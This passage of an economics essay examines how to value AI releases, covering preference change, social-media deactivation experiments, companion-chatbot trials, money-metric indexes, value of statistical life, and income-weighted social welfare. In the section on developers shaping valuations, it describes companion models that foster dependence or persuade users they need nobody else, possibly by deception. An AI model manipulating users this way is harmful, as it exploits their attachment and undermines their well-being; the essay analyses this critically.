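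### Four explanations for the same two prices

Subscription records would show people joining at a low price and later staying at a higher one. This could happen for several reasons, so the records would not show which figure to use.

| Explanation | What a user might say | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gap between WTP and WTA | "I would always have wanted more to lose it than I'd pay to get it." | The two prices differ just as much on the day of release |
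| Better information | "I didn't know how useful it would be." | People offer more after a short trial or an accurate description |
| Habit or dependence | "I feel awful without it." | The price falls after some time away |
| Changed tastes | "I now enjoy this more than going out." | The price stays high after time away, and better information would not have raised the first price |

Researchers can remove the ordinary gap by asking both questions at both dates. Suppose they get these answers:

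| | Before release | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Most a user would pay for a year | $5 | $40 |
| Least a user would accept to go without | $12 | $100 |

The value rises about eightfold by either measure, not twentyfold. It goes from $0.5bn to $4bn by willingness to pay (WTP) and from $1.2bn to $10bn by willingness to accept (WTA), so the benefit still crosses the $2bn line.

The researchers could test for dependence by paying a random group of users to stop for two months and then asking again what they would pay. If the answer fell from $40 to $15, habit would account for $25 of the $40, and the remaining benefit of $1.5bn would be less than the harm. If the answer stayed at $40, better information or a lasting change in taste would explain the amount.

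Learning from an experience and being changed by it are hard to separate. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. If a year with an AI companion is like that, no description could have made the first answer of $5 well informed.

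### Paying people to leave a platform

The best evidence on how time away from a product affects its value comes from social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was $100. About 1,700 people asked for $102 or less, and the researchers paid a random group of them to deactivate before the 2018 US midterm elections.

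Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day and raised reported well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement. Weeks after they could return, people who had left were using the Facebook app 22% less than the others. But the price they asked for another month away fell by at most about a seventh. Habit therefore seems to explain some of Facebook's measured value but not most of it, at least for people willing to leave for a fairly small payment.

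Those people left while their friends stayed. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studied how a platform's value to its users changes when everyone leaves. The researchers asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others stayed on. The students then named their price for leaving if other participants at their university were also paid to leave. Finally, they said whether they would need a payment, or would give one up, to have all participants deactivate, themselves included. The researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university.

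The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives these averages for TikTok:

| Who leaves for four weeks | Average value of keeping TikTok |
|---|---|
| One user alone | $55 |
| One user, after others on campus have left | $39 |
| Everyone, valued by users | −$24 |
| Everyone, valued by users and non-users | −$43 |

An analyst who asked users only about quitting while others stayed would record a $55 benefit from a product that the average user would pay $24 to remove from campus. According to Bursztyn and colleagues' 2023 draft, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users would be better off if the platform did not exist. The most common reason these users gave for using it anyway was fear of missing out.

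This reversal doesn't require anyone's tastes to change. The two questions compare using the product with different alternatives:

value of staying = well-being as a user − well-being as the only person without it

value of the product = well-being as a user − well-being if nobody had it

A popular product can make life worse for people who don't use it, which raises the first value but doesn't change the second. Students might instead have answered as they did because they disliked technology companies or found the last question confusing. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, and the value stayed large and positive when everyone had to give them up.

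The surveys behind the $183bn estimate of AI's consumer surplus asked each person about giving up AI alone. A job applicant might demand a lot to be the only one without a model to polish applications, even if applicants would be just as well off if none of them had one. Much of what people do with AI, such as writing code or looking things up, is probably more like using maps than using TikTok. A companion could be more like TikTok. If users' friends call less often because they have companions of their own, part of the $100 compensates users for being left out. If users would accept $15 each when everyone gives up the companion together, they value it at $1.5bn in total, which is less than the harm.

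The pace of releases can create a similar trap. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked iPhone owners whether Apple should release a new model every year or every other year, 91% preferred every other year. The question was hypothetical and didn't measure the dollar value of the difference, but the answers suggest that buying each new version is weak evidence that people want new versions so often.

### Chatbots that change their users

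Trials with chatbots have begun to show which of the four explanations applies to AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Only people who had preferred AI rated its support above a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose AI next time, whatever their original preference.

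This could still reflect better information, because someone who expected little from a chatbot may have found it better than they expected. Shi and colleagues also followed 981 people who talked to an AI every day for 28 days. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations were about personal matters.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence of dependence in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of one language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

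Users came to want the product more without enjoying it more, which is not what we would expect if they were simply discovering a good product. In the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Users also became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the warm versions and in the final week, when they were about to lose access. They felt less understood as the weeks passed, and the month of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

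The effects on attachment were modest. Averaged over the month, sadness at parting was 6 points higher with the warm versions. Other trials are more reassuring. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, with three weeks of playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial of this design with 183 people, in which the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. A follow-up four weeks after the trial found that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

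*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports that in a four-week trial with 981 people, those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not assign how much people used it, so it is hard to tell whether heavy use left people worse off or lonely people used it more.

Chatbots can also change opinions unrelated to the product. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that even short conversations can do this. A change in moral values could alter how much people would pay to protect strangers or future generations, and so change the dollar value of harms as well as benefits.

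### Whose valuation should count?

An analyst could use only the preferences people had before the release. That gives a developer no credit for talking people into wanting its product, but it also undervalues anything people must learn to enjoy. Circumstances shape earlier preferences too. People sometimes stop wanting what they think they cannot have, like the fox in the fable Elster discusses in *Sour Grapes*, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. This is one kind of adaptive preference, and it might lead a lonely person who has given up on company to offer only $5 for an AI companion.

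Using only later preferences is worse because, as Elster points out, people whose preferences adapt without limit will be satisfied whatever anyone does, so the test could never reject anything. Using later preferences can also shrink the estimated harm. Suppose each user sees less of their friends because of the companion. Before the release they would have demanded $30 a year to accept that, but a year later they would demand only $5. Across 100 million users, the same loss comes to $3bn a year by their earlier preferences and $0.5bn by their later ones.

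The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes giving weight to what a person values at different times. If a dollar is worth the same to the user at both dates, the companion passes when the later valuation gets more than about 16% of the weight, which brings the weighted average above $20. Choosing the weight is difficult. Even if the weight on the later valuation is low, a developer could get the companion to pass by making users more attached to it. If users demanded $1,000 to give it up, the later valuation would need only 1.5% of the weight.

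Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid weights by counting one option as better than another only if people never choose the second when both are available. They treat the date of a choice as something that can affect what people choose but is not part of what they get. Compensating variation then becomes a range. If the whole gap in the companion example comes from the date, users would pay $4 for the companion at either date and refuse to pay $150 at either date. At prices between $5 and $100, their choice would depend on the date. The release passes if it does less than $0.5bn of harm and fails if it does more than $10bn, but the method gives no verdict if the harm is $2bn. For a spreadsheet program whose value rose from $50 to $60, the range would seldom affect the decision.

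*The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) counts a change as an improvement if people prefer their new situation to the one they just left, judging by the tastes they have now. Someone might refuse to pay $20 a month for daily conversations but accept one a week for $5. Once used to that, they might pay $8 more for a second, and later another $7 to talk every day. Because they approve each step, the whole path counts as an improvement, even though it ends with the $20 purchase they would have refused at the start.

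A chain of such improvements could in principle lead people back to where they began. Von Weizsäcker proves that this cannot happen if preferences are adaptive, meaning that people value what they have more highly than they would if they had something else. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) argues that welfare economics can survive changing tastes only if preferences are adaptive in this sense. But a developer could still manipulate people by designing the steps, even if they never lead back to the start. The method also does not count falling enjoyment, as long as people keep choosing more.

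Analysts could instead try to estimate what people would want if they were well informed and not manipulated. Philosophers call this laundering preferences. Bernheim and Rangel allow a version in which analysts ignore choices that people made while confused or manipulated, but they acknowledge that data on choices alone cannot always show which choices to ignore. In the companion example, an analyst who attributed $70 of the $100 to dependence would get a benefit of $3bn and approve the release, while one who attributed $85 to dependence would get $1.5bn and reject it.

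Sugden (2021) objects that this approach assumes an "inner rational agent" without psychological evidence that one exists. People may have no settled preference underneath the confusion. *The opportunity criterion* (Sugden, 2004) instead proposes valuing people's opportunity to get whatever they want at the time they want it. Sugden's *Opportunity and Preference Learning* adds that people can regard their future preferences as their own, even if they don't know what those will be or would not choose them now. On this view, people should be free to buy the companion and to leave it, and nobody has to decide between $5 and $100.

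That supports releasing the companion and making it easy to cancel, but it gives no total to compare with $2bn of harm to other people. Sugden also accepts that some people would want outside limits on harmful and addictive products, though he considers such cases exceptional. His approach also misses a problem shown by the social media experiments. A student can leave TikTok but can't get a campus without it by acting alone, so offering everyone one more product can take away something many of them would prefer.

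### When a developer can shape the answer

All these approaches become harder to apply when the developer can influence what users want. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system may become very good at satisfying desires it has helped to create, so people's choices are not always independent evidence of their welfare. If the companion's benefit is measured as the amount users would demand to give it up, a developer can raise the measured benefit by making them miss it more. If an update raised that amount from $100 to $150 without making the companion more enjoyable, the measured benefit would rise from $10bn to $15bn, and the release could do $15bn of harm and still break even.

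A developer could change what people want without intending to. Kirk and colleagues note that companies typically train models to win approval in short conversations, but in their trial, early ratings overstated how engaging people later found a warm model. They also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and scored how much each one seeks a relationship with its user. Scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Moderately warm models produced the most attachment in the trial, so a developer that followed its users' ratings could end up with a model about that warm.

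One reply is that every successful innovation changes tastes. People learn to like coffee, and piano lessons make them value music they used to find dull. If analysts refused to count any preference that a product has shaped, they would leave out much of the value of education and art. They would also favour whatever shaped tastes earlier, including advertising and older technologies.

That is a good argument against using only the earlier $5, but the later $100 needs checking too. A piano student usually enjoys music more as they come to want it more, and may be glad of the lessons even after giving up the piano. An AI companion, by contrast, might become harder to leave even as people enjoy it less. Researchers independent of the developer can test which kind of change is happening by giving people access at random, tracking their enjoyment and well-being, and asking for their valuations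 again after a break. They can also ask what payment people would accept to give up the product if everyone else gave it up too.

A regulator could then count a rise in users' valuation only if it lasted through the break and their enjoyment had not fallen. Music lessons would probably pass this test. In the companion example, willingness to pay fell to $15 after two months away, so the release would fail.

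Lasting persuasion could still pass this test. If a model permanently convinced its users that they needed nobody else, they might report enjoying the model and value it just as highly after a break. No valuation by those users would reveal the problem. A regulator would have to examine how the model changed their minds, including whether it deceived them and whether the developer had trained it to keep them talking.

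## Can a better index replace sums at market prices?

In the two-good example, one change was worth +$200 at the old prices and −$35 at the new ones. Money-metric utility removes that contradiction for a single person. An analyst chooses a set of reference prices and a description of the person's tastes, then asks what income would make the person as well off at those prices as each outcome does:

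money metric of an outcome = least spending, at the reference prices, that gives the same well-being

The better outcome always has the higher figure, because it costs more to match.

### One set of purchases, three answers

The person in that example went from 5 cognitive services and 10 units of care, at $10 each, to 30 services at $1 and 5 units of care at $12. To apply the money metric, the analyst needs a utility function, which ranks every combination of the two goods. This one expresses the tastes assumed earlier, which fit both sets of purchases:

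well-being = care − 12.92 × (5 ÷ cognitive services)<sup>0.387</sup>

Well-being rises from −2.92 to −1.46, a gain equal to 1.46 units of care. At the old prices, the person would have needed $14.60 more than their $150 to be that well off without the release. At the new prices, they have $90 but would need only $72.50 to be as well off as they were before the release.

Other functions fit the same purchases. The person spent exactly a third of their budget on cognitive services both times, so perhaps they always would. Or the extra services may lose value quickly, so that all 25 together are worth only 3.75 units of care.

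| Tastes assumed | Money metric at old prices | Money metric at new prices |
|---|---|---|
| Extra services lose value gradually (the function above) | $150 → $164.60 (+10%) | $72.50 → $90 (+24%) |
| A third of any budget goes on services | $150 → $171.70 (+14%) | $78.60 → $90 (+14%) |
| Extra services lose value quickly | $150 → $137.50 (−8%) | $105 → $90 (−14%) |

Within each row, the reference prices can change the size of the result but not its sign. The order in which the goods arrive, which mattered for chained consumption, makes no difference either. But the sign depends on tastes, and two observations are too few to identify them. An experiment that sold cognitive services at $5 before the release would help identify them. With $150 to spend and care priced at $10, the person would buy about 8 services if the function above were right, and 10 if they always spent a third of their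 budget on services.

### When people get richer or change their tastes

In the middle row, the percentage gain is the same at any prices because the person's spending shares don't depend on income. Real households' spending shares do depend on income. *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences* (Jaravel and Lashkari, 2023) estimates how much this matters for the United States. It measures real consumption with a money metric at one year's prices, and compares richer and poorer households in the same year to learn how people's purchases change as they get richer.

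Between 1955 and 2019, prices rose by about 700% for the households with the highest incomes and 875% for those with the lowest, because the things that richer people buy became relatively cheaper. The correction for this is:

growth in real consumption = (growth in spending − household's inflation) ÷ (1 + Λ)

Here Λ is the percentage by which the price index since the reference year is higher for a household with 1% more real consumption. If Λ is −0.05, growth calculated as 2% without adjusting for Λ is really 2.1%.

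At 2019 prices, the correction lowers average US growth over the period from 2.07% to 1.89% a year. At 1984 prices, it instead raises growth between 1984 and 2019, according to the New York Fed's summary, *Measuring Price Inflation and Growth in Economic Well‑Being with Income‑Dependent Preferences* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024). Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. *The Empirical Welfare Content of International Price and Income Comparisons* (2025) notes that many reference living standards are possible and give different results.

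A correction of 0.18 percentage points a year is modest, though it is larger than the 0.11-point gap between the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes over the same years. The correction could be much larger for a release that quickly made tutoring and legal advice cheap, since richer people buy more of both. But the method uses richer households as a guide to what others will buy when their incomes rise, and even the richest households have not yet bought anything at the prices that will follow a release.

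Jaravel and Lashkari's main results assume that tastes stay the same. Baqaee and Burstein (2021), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, let tastes change but compare the two situations using only one set of them. In their view, nobody can meaningfully compare a child's enjoyment of cartoons with the same person's enjoyment of coffee as an adult. An analyst can still ask which of two budgets the adult would prefer.

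Suppose the price of AI services falls by 10% while a person's tastes shift towards them, raising their share of the person's spending from 10% to 30%. The price cut is worth about 1% of income under the old tastes and about 3% under the new ones. If prices and tastes change together at a steady rate, chained real consumption rises by about 2%, which matches neither value.

Baqaee and Burstein use final tastes to evaluate past changes and find initial tastes more convenient for future ones. In both cases the analyst needs only today's spending shares and an estimate of how readily people substitute one good for another. The choice can make a large difference. Measured US productivity rose by 60% between 1947 and 2014, and would have risen by 78% if the mix of industries had stayed as it was in 1947. If the mix changed only because people became richer or their tastes changed, the rise that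 matters for welfare was 47%.

A regulator assessing the AI companion would use the $5 valuation when looking ahead and the $100 valuation when looking back, so it could reach opposite verdicts while applying this method correctly both times.

### From one person to everyone

A money metric can take prices as given for one household, but not for a whole society, because a society's spending changes prices. In the two-good example, $14.60 would buy one person 1.46 more units of care at the old prices. If 100 million people each received $14.60 and the number of carers stayed the same, most of the money would go into higher prices for care. Baqaee and Burstein therefore separate microeconomic welfare, which compares budgets, from macroeconomic welfare, which compares what the economy can produce. They find that the microeconomic measure fell further than the macroeconomic one in the COVID-19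 recession.

Another difficulty is that people can disagree about whether a change is good. Baqaee and Burstein (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity with Heterogeneous Agents*, measure the labour and other resources that would be left over after the winners had compensated the losers. This solves one of the earlier puzzles, where income moved from Dev to Cara and their compensating variations added up to +$26 although the economy produced nothing extra. Restoring both people to their original well-being would use up all 100 units of each good, so the surplus is zero.

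The surplus does not solve Scitovsky's puzzle. If Ann and Ben's goods are the resources, Ben could compensate Ann after the release with half a cognitive service left over, and Ann could compensate Ben after the withdrawal with half a unit of care left over. Both changes have a positive surplus, so a regulator using this measure could still approve the release and then its reversal.

### Living standards inferred from the price of safety

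Trammell and Jones avoid reference prices by using the value of a statistical life (VSL). By their formula, a person's lifetime well-being equals their VSL multiplied by the well-being they would get from an extra dollar. Nobody can observe that second quantity, but economists can infer from interest rates how fast people expect it to fall.

Suppose people can earn 5% by saving and are impatient by 1% a year. They will save until they expect an extra dollar next year to be worth about 4% less than one today. If a dollar next year were worth more than that, they would save more. This gives:

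growth in lifetime well-being = growth in VSL + impatience − interest rate

For the United States from 1940 to 2024, the VSL formula gives growth in well-being of 6.0% + 1% − 4.7% = 2.3% a year, which compounds to a nearly sevenfold rise. With a different VSL series, which rises in proportion to income, the rise is fivefold. In standard calculations, which use a fixed utility function where extra consumption matters less and less, well-being only doubles. The VSL formula uses current dollars throughout, so it needs no price index, and it can reflect new goods, better health or cleaner air without anyone listing them.

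If new goods account for the gap, some of the acceptable extinction risks calculated earlier from fixed utility functions are too low. With γ at 2, Jones's ceiling of 7 on well-being limited the acceptable risk to 1 in 7, or about 14%. If new goods raised the ceiling to 14, the limit would be 57%.

But the estimate is fragile. Trammell and Jones assume the interest rate is one percentage point above the return on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. The table uses the VSL series that rises in proportion to income.

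| Interest rate | Lifetime well-being in 2024 as a multiple of 1940 |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| 1 point higher (baseline) | 5.1 |
| 2 points higher | 2.2 |
| 3 points higher | about 1 |
| 4 points higher | 0.4 |

The result depends almost as much on how VSL responds to income. Well-being rises only about 1.3-fold if the income elasticity of VSL is 0.7 instead of 1, and about 21-fold if the elasticity is 1.3.

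In the sevenfold estimate, all the growth came before 1980, and well-being then fell by about a fifth. A real fall would be surprising, because Americans have since gained the internet and many new medicines. It more likely reflects a mismatch in the data, because the figures up to 1980 come from a single study of young men's wages, while the 2024 figure is the Department of Transportation's. Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, worries that we may learn little from such an extension to the present.

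Trammell and Jones, as quoted in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, also acknowledge that people may have become more averse to dying for reasons such as "a loss of belief in a heavenly afterlife", which their formula would count as an improvement in life. Trammell adds that workers' beliefs about danger may have changed more than the danger itself. If miners once underestimated the risk of mining, the extra pay they accepted would make their estimated VSL too low. The evidence still gives some reason to think consumption measures miss a large part of past progress, but it does not show how large.

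### Forecasting with a measure of the past

To use this formula before a release, an analyst would have to forecast VSL and the value of an extra dollar under every release option. Today's interest rates reflect only what savers already expect, so the analyst could not use them to infer the effect of a surprising model.

A forecast of VSL alone could be misleading, because VSL could fall even as people become better off. Trammell notes that some new goods might raise the value of an extra dollar by more than they raise well-being. If a model made the rest of someone's life 20% better but made an extra dollar worth 50% more, a $10m VSL would fall to $8m.

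One release would also probably change VSL by far less than the errors in measuring it. If a model improved lifetime well-being by 0.1% and the value of a dollar stayed the same, a $10m VSL would rise by $10,000. The Department of Transportation's and the OECD's figures for the United States differ by $5.7m.

Researchers could give a random half of a group access to the model and ask everyone how much extra pay they would want for a slightly riskier job. If the standard deviation of the answers were as large as their average, reliably detecting a 0.1% effect would require about 16 million people in each half. A trial of ordinary size could detect only a much larger effect.

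### Deaths, healthy years and satisfaction

An analyst could count expected deaths instead of dollars, which treats a poor person's death the same as a rich person's. But this treats a death at 90 the same as a death at 20 and gives no weight to illness. Health economists deal with both problems by multiplying each year of life by a weight for health, with 1 for full health and 0 for death. *How to value a person's life* describes this as a separate tradition from willingness to pay and tries to reconcile the two.

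Life-satisfaction years cover more of life. One unit is a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year.

The three units can disagree about the same release. Suppose one has these effects:

| Effect | Deaths | Healthy years | Life-satisfaction years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: 1,000 expected deaths, each losing 40 healthy years | +1,000 | −40,000 | −200,000 |
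| 2 million patients in less pain for a year | 0 | +60,000 | +400,000 |
| 30 million users slightly lonelier for a year | 0 | 0 | −300,000 |
| Total | +1,000 | +20,000 | −100,000 |

The healthy-years total is based on the patients' weight rising from 0.80 to 0.83. If it rose only to 0.81, the total would be −20,000. In the last column, the people who die would have scored 7 for satisfaction, and a life at 2 counts as no better than being dead, so each lost year subtracts 5 points. If that neutral point were 5, each lost year would subtract 2 points and the total would be +20,000. Survey answers alone do not determine where the neutral point is, or whether a rise from 3 to 4 is as good as a rise from 7 to 8.

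These units also weight ages differently from VSL. Viscusi (2020), in *Wellbeing measures of mortality risks*, points out that reported happiness tends to fall until middle age and then rise, while VSL rises and then falls. An analyst who valued each year of life by its happiness would therefore give less weight to the years that people pay most to protect.

None of these units includes the $60bn that users gain in the invented release. To compare that gain with the 40,000 healthy years lost in the catastrophe, an analyst has to put a dollar value on a healthy year. At $100,000 per year, the users' gain is worth 600,000 years and outweighs the catastrophe, but at $2m per year it is worth only 30,000 years, which is less than the loss. Some economists avoid putting a price on life by comparing years of life lost with years spent in poverty, but someone still has to decide how many years of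 poverty are as bad as one year lost.

### Dashboards and composite scores

A dashboard reports several measures without adding them up. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators to complement GDP, according to B360's *UN proposes global dashboard of 31 indicators to complement GDP* (2026). A dashboard can show a regulator a harm that a total would hide. But if a release improved 20 indicators and worsened 11, the regulator would still have to weigh them. Counting the indicators would weight them equally, so splitting one into two would double its weight.

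A composite score combines several measures using weights its designers chose. The American Economic Association calls some of these scores "mashup" indices, including the Human Development Index, which covers income, education and life expectancy. Because that index includes income, any weights, even equal ones, imply a price for an extra year of life expectancy.

Suppose a score is the average of income, scaled from $0 to $100,000 a year, and life expectancy, scaled from 20 to 85 years. One more year of life expectancy then counts as much as about $1,540 of yearly income. If the life-expectancy scale ran from 60 to 85 instead, that year would count as much as $4,000, though nobody chose either value deliberately.

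Jones and Klenow's welfare index takes its weights from a model of expected utility. Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being* gives the example of France, where consumption per person was 60% of the American level in 2007 but some other indicators looked better. Deriving the weights from a model at least provides a reason for each one, and a critic can change an assumption and recalculate the score.

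Ruan proposes a broader measure for an economy with highly capable AI. Under this measure, a system's value is how much it adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, compared with what would happen without the system. The main result is a profile covering physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, along with people's control over their own lives. Decision-makers may also calculate a summary score, but a good score does not excuse a breach of minimum standards for health, freedom from manipulation, treatment of minorities or the environment. Ruan accepts that the weights and minimum standards are "not technical facts" and need public justification.

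The minimum standards would be hard to apply to a widely used model. Ruan would not allow a high score to justify a system that "pushes anyone below" basic standards of flourishing. A model with 100 million users would breach that rule if it seriously harmed one user in a million, or 100 people. Withholding the model could also leave some patients below the same standards. A regulator would have to decide how many people, at what level of risk, count as a breach. That requires the weighing the standards were meant to limit.

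Ruan's most practical suggestion is to recalculate the ranking with different weights. If restricted release ranks above full release under every plausible set of weights, nobody needs to agree on one set. Otherwise, the regulator at least knows which disagreement about weights changes the ranking.

### What an index for releases would have to fix in advance

A developer who chooses the index after seeing the results can pick a flattering one. Someone independent of the developer would therefore have to set the reference date, basket, population and weights before the results are known.

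The reference date should be the same for every release option. Suppose full release would make the person in the two-good example better off by 1.46 units of care and raise the price of care to $12, while restricted release would make them better off by 1.6 units and leave the price at $10. If each option is valued at the prices it would produce, full release is worth $17.50 and restricted release $16, although the person would prefer restricted release. At the old prices, full release is worth $14.60 and restricted release $16, which matches the person's preference. This is a good reason to use the prices and tastes from just before the decision, even though doing so gives no credit for tastes that people would later be glad to have acquired.

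The basket must include whatever the release might make scarcer or more expensive, as well as what it makes cheaper. It also needs a rule for goods that don't exist yet, such as starting each one at its reservation price. Otherwise, an index based on old purchases would give a new medicine no weight.

The choice of population can reverse the result. If 10 million users each gain $14.60 and 1 million workers each lose $200, the users together gain $146m, but the two groups together lose $54m. The index would also need a rule for people in other countries and for people not yet born.

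The weights will probably be the hardest to agree on, but reviewers may not need exact figures. In the example with 2 million patients, the loss from the catastrophe is 40,000 healthy years, so the benefit equals that loss if a year of reduced pain adds 0.02 to each patient's health weight. Reviewers who disagree about whether the figure is 0.03 or 0.05 can still agree that the release passes on that measure.

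## Can a social welfare function replace the sum of dollars?

A social welfare function ranks outcomes by the well-being of everyone in them, so it needs a rule for how much each person's gain or loss counts. The legal scholar Matthew Adler developed the idea into a method for government decisions. Duke University's description of his 2019 book, *Measuring Social Welfare*, calls cost-benefit analysis "biased towards the rich" because it measures effects in dollars.

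Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, describes three steps. Analysts predict each person's income, health and length of life under every option, with a probability for each outcome. They convert each person's situation into a number, *w*, for lifetime well-being. Then they combine the numbers, usually by one of two rules:

utilitarian total = *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>N</sub>

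prioritarian total = *g*(*w*<sub>1</sub>) + *g*(*w*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *g*(*w*<sub>N</sub>)

The function *g* rises with well-being, but more and more slowly, as a square root does. A prioritarian therefore gives more weight to the same gain in well-being when it goes to someone worse off.

In *Prioritarianism in Practice*, Adler and Norheim (2022) retell an example from the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit. A family can move to a city, where its ill child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where its healthy child would thrive. The last two columns show results under two possible versions of *g*.

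| | Healthy child | Ill child | Sum | Sum of √*w* | Sum of −100 ÷ *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 | 7.6 | −15.0 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 | 8.0 | −15.1 |

A utilitarian and a prioritarian who uses square roots both choose the suburb. With the more sharply curved function, the city scores slightly higher. Prioritarians can therefore disagree about a release, depending on how much priority they give to the worse off.

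### Weighting dollars by income

Analysts can approximate the utilitarian total by multiplying each person's dollars by an equity weight:

equity weight = (average income ÷ own income)<sup>η</sup>

η measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, as γ does in the growth models. Suppose a release brings $60bn of gains to people on $80,000 a year and $5bn of losses to people on $8,000. If the reference income is $80,000 instead of the average, the gain stays at $60bn and only the weighted value of the loss changes.

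| η | Weight on the loss | Weighted loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary cost-benefit analysis) | 1 | $5bn | +$55bn |
| 1 | 10 | $50bn | +$10bn |
| 1.3 | 20 | $100bn | −$40bn |
| 1.5 | 31.6 | $158bn | −$98bn |

The release stops being worthwhile when η exceeds about 1.08. A different reference income would change the size of the net value but not its sign, as long as the analyst weights every gain and loss.

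Equity weights are accurate only for small changes, as Adler warns. At η = 1, well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so each additional dollar a person loses reduces their well-being more than the one before. If 100 million people lose $50 each, the $5bn loss weighs $50bn, as in the table. If 1 million people lose $5,000 each, the same total weighs about $78bn and the release fails. An analyst therefore has to predict how many people will share the loss as well as its total.

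Equity weights also need care when applied to deaths. If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is proportional to income, it might be $10m for someone on $80,000 and $1m for someone on $8,000. At η = 1, the equity weight brings both to $10m. At η = 1.5, it brings the poorer person's to $31.6m, which implausibly implies that death takes about three times as much well-being from the poorer person. An analyst who uses a high η should calculate the harm of a death from the same well-being function instead of weighting existing VSLs.

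### Where η comes from

Economists infer η from several kinds of behaviour and from surveys. These invented observations show how:

| Evidence | Observation | Implied η |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | People who are impatient by 1% a year earn 5% interest and let their consumption grow by 2% a year | 2 |
| Insurance | Someone on $50,000 would pay about $1,000 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses $10,000 | 1 |
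| Taxes | A tax meant to hurt everyone equally takes 20% of a person's income and 30% of their next dollar | 1.6 |
| Life satisfaction | Every doubling of income raises satisfaction by the same amount | 1 |

Choices about saving and insurance show how people trade off money between their own possible futures. Using them to weigh one person's loss against another's gain requires a further moral judgement. The estimates fall on both sides of 1.08, so they do not determine the answer in the example.

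Governments have used similar values of η. The 2022 edition of the UK's Green Book suggested 1.3 for equity weights, although the Treasury uses 1.0 for discounting. In the United States, Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance on analysing regulations. The 2023 version let agencies present income-weighted totals and suggested an η of 1.4. The 2003 version, now back in force, only asks agencies to describe separately who gains and who loses.

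President Trump has since revoked the executive order that began the rewrite, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also restored the 1992 version of the companion guidance for federal programs. A US agency that followed the current guidance would therefore report the example as +$55bn and describe the poorer group's loss separately.

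Without weights, moving a dollar from a rich person to a poor one has no net value, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis is a poor fit for policies whose main purpose is to move money. Speck (2026) reports in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* that Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center want the White House to exempt tax and transfer rules from its requirements.

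The main economic argument against weights is that cash transfers redistribute more cheaply. At η = 1.5, an analyst would approve a policy that took $30 from people living on $80,000 for every dollar it gave to people living on $8,000, even though sending that dollar directly would cost little more than a dollar. In the example, the winners could pay the losers $5bn and keep $55bn, and the release would then pass at any η. This is a good reason to prefer compensation to blocking a release, but only if somebody will pay it. No tax system automatically compensates losers who live abroad.

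### Pricing AI in 525 jobs

An AI company can also use welfare weights to decide how widely to sell a model and at what price. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, model a company that is the only seller of an AI able to do a particular job at half the cost of a worker. The company cares about profit, social welfare and keeping wages stable. Its best price satisfies:

(price − cost) ÷ price = *M* ÷ ε

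Here ε is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. A company that cares only about profit sets *M* at 1. Caring about welfare lowers *M*, because a lower price lets more people benefit, while caring about displaced workers raises it. If ε is 3, the company charges 50% above cost when *M* is 1 and 20% above cost when *M* is 0.5.

Lehr and Restrepo calculate prices for 525 US occupations. The table shows markups over cost.

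| What the company values | At launch | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total welfare | 15% | 20% |
| Profit, welfare, equality and stable wages | 33% for AI that replaces low-paid work, 15% for high-paid work | 20% |

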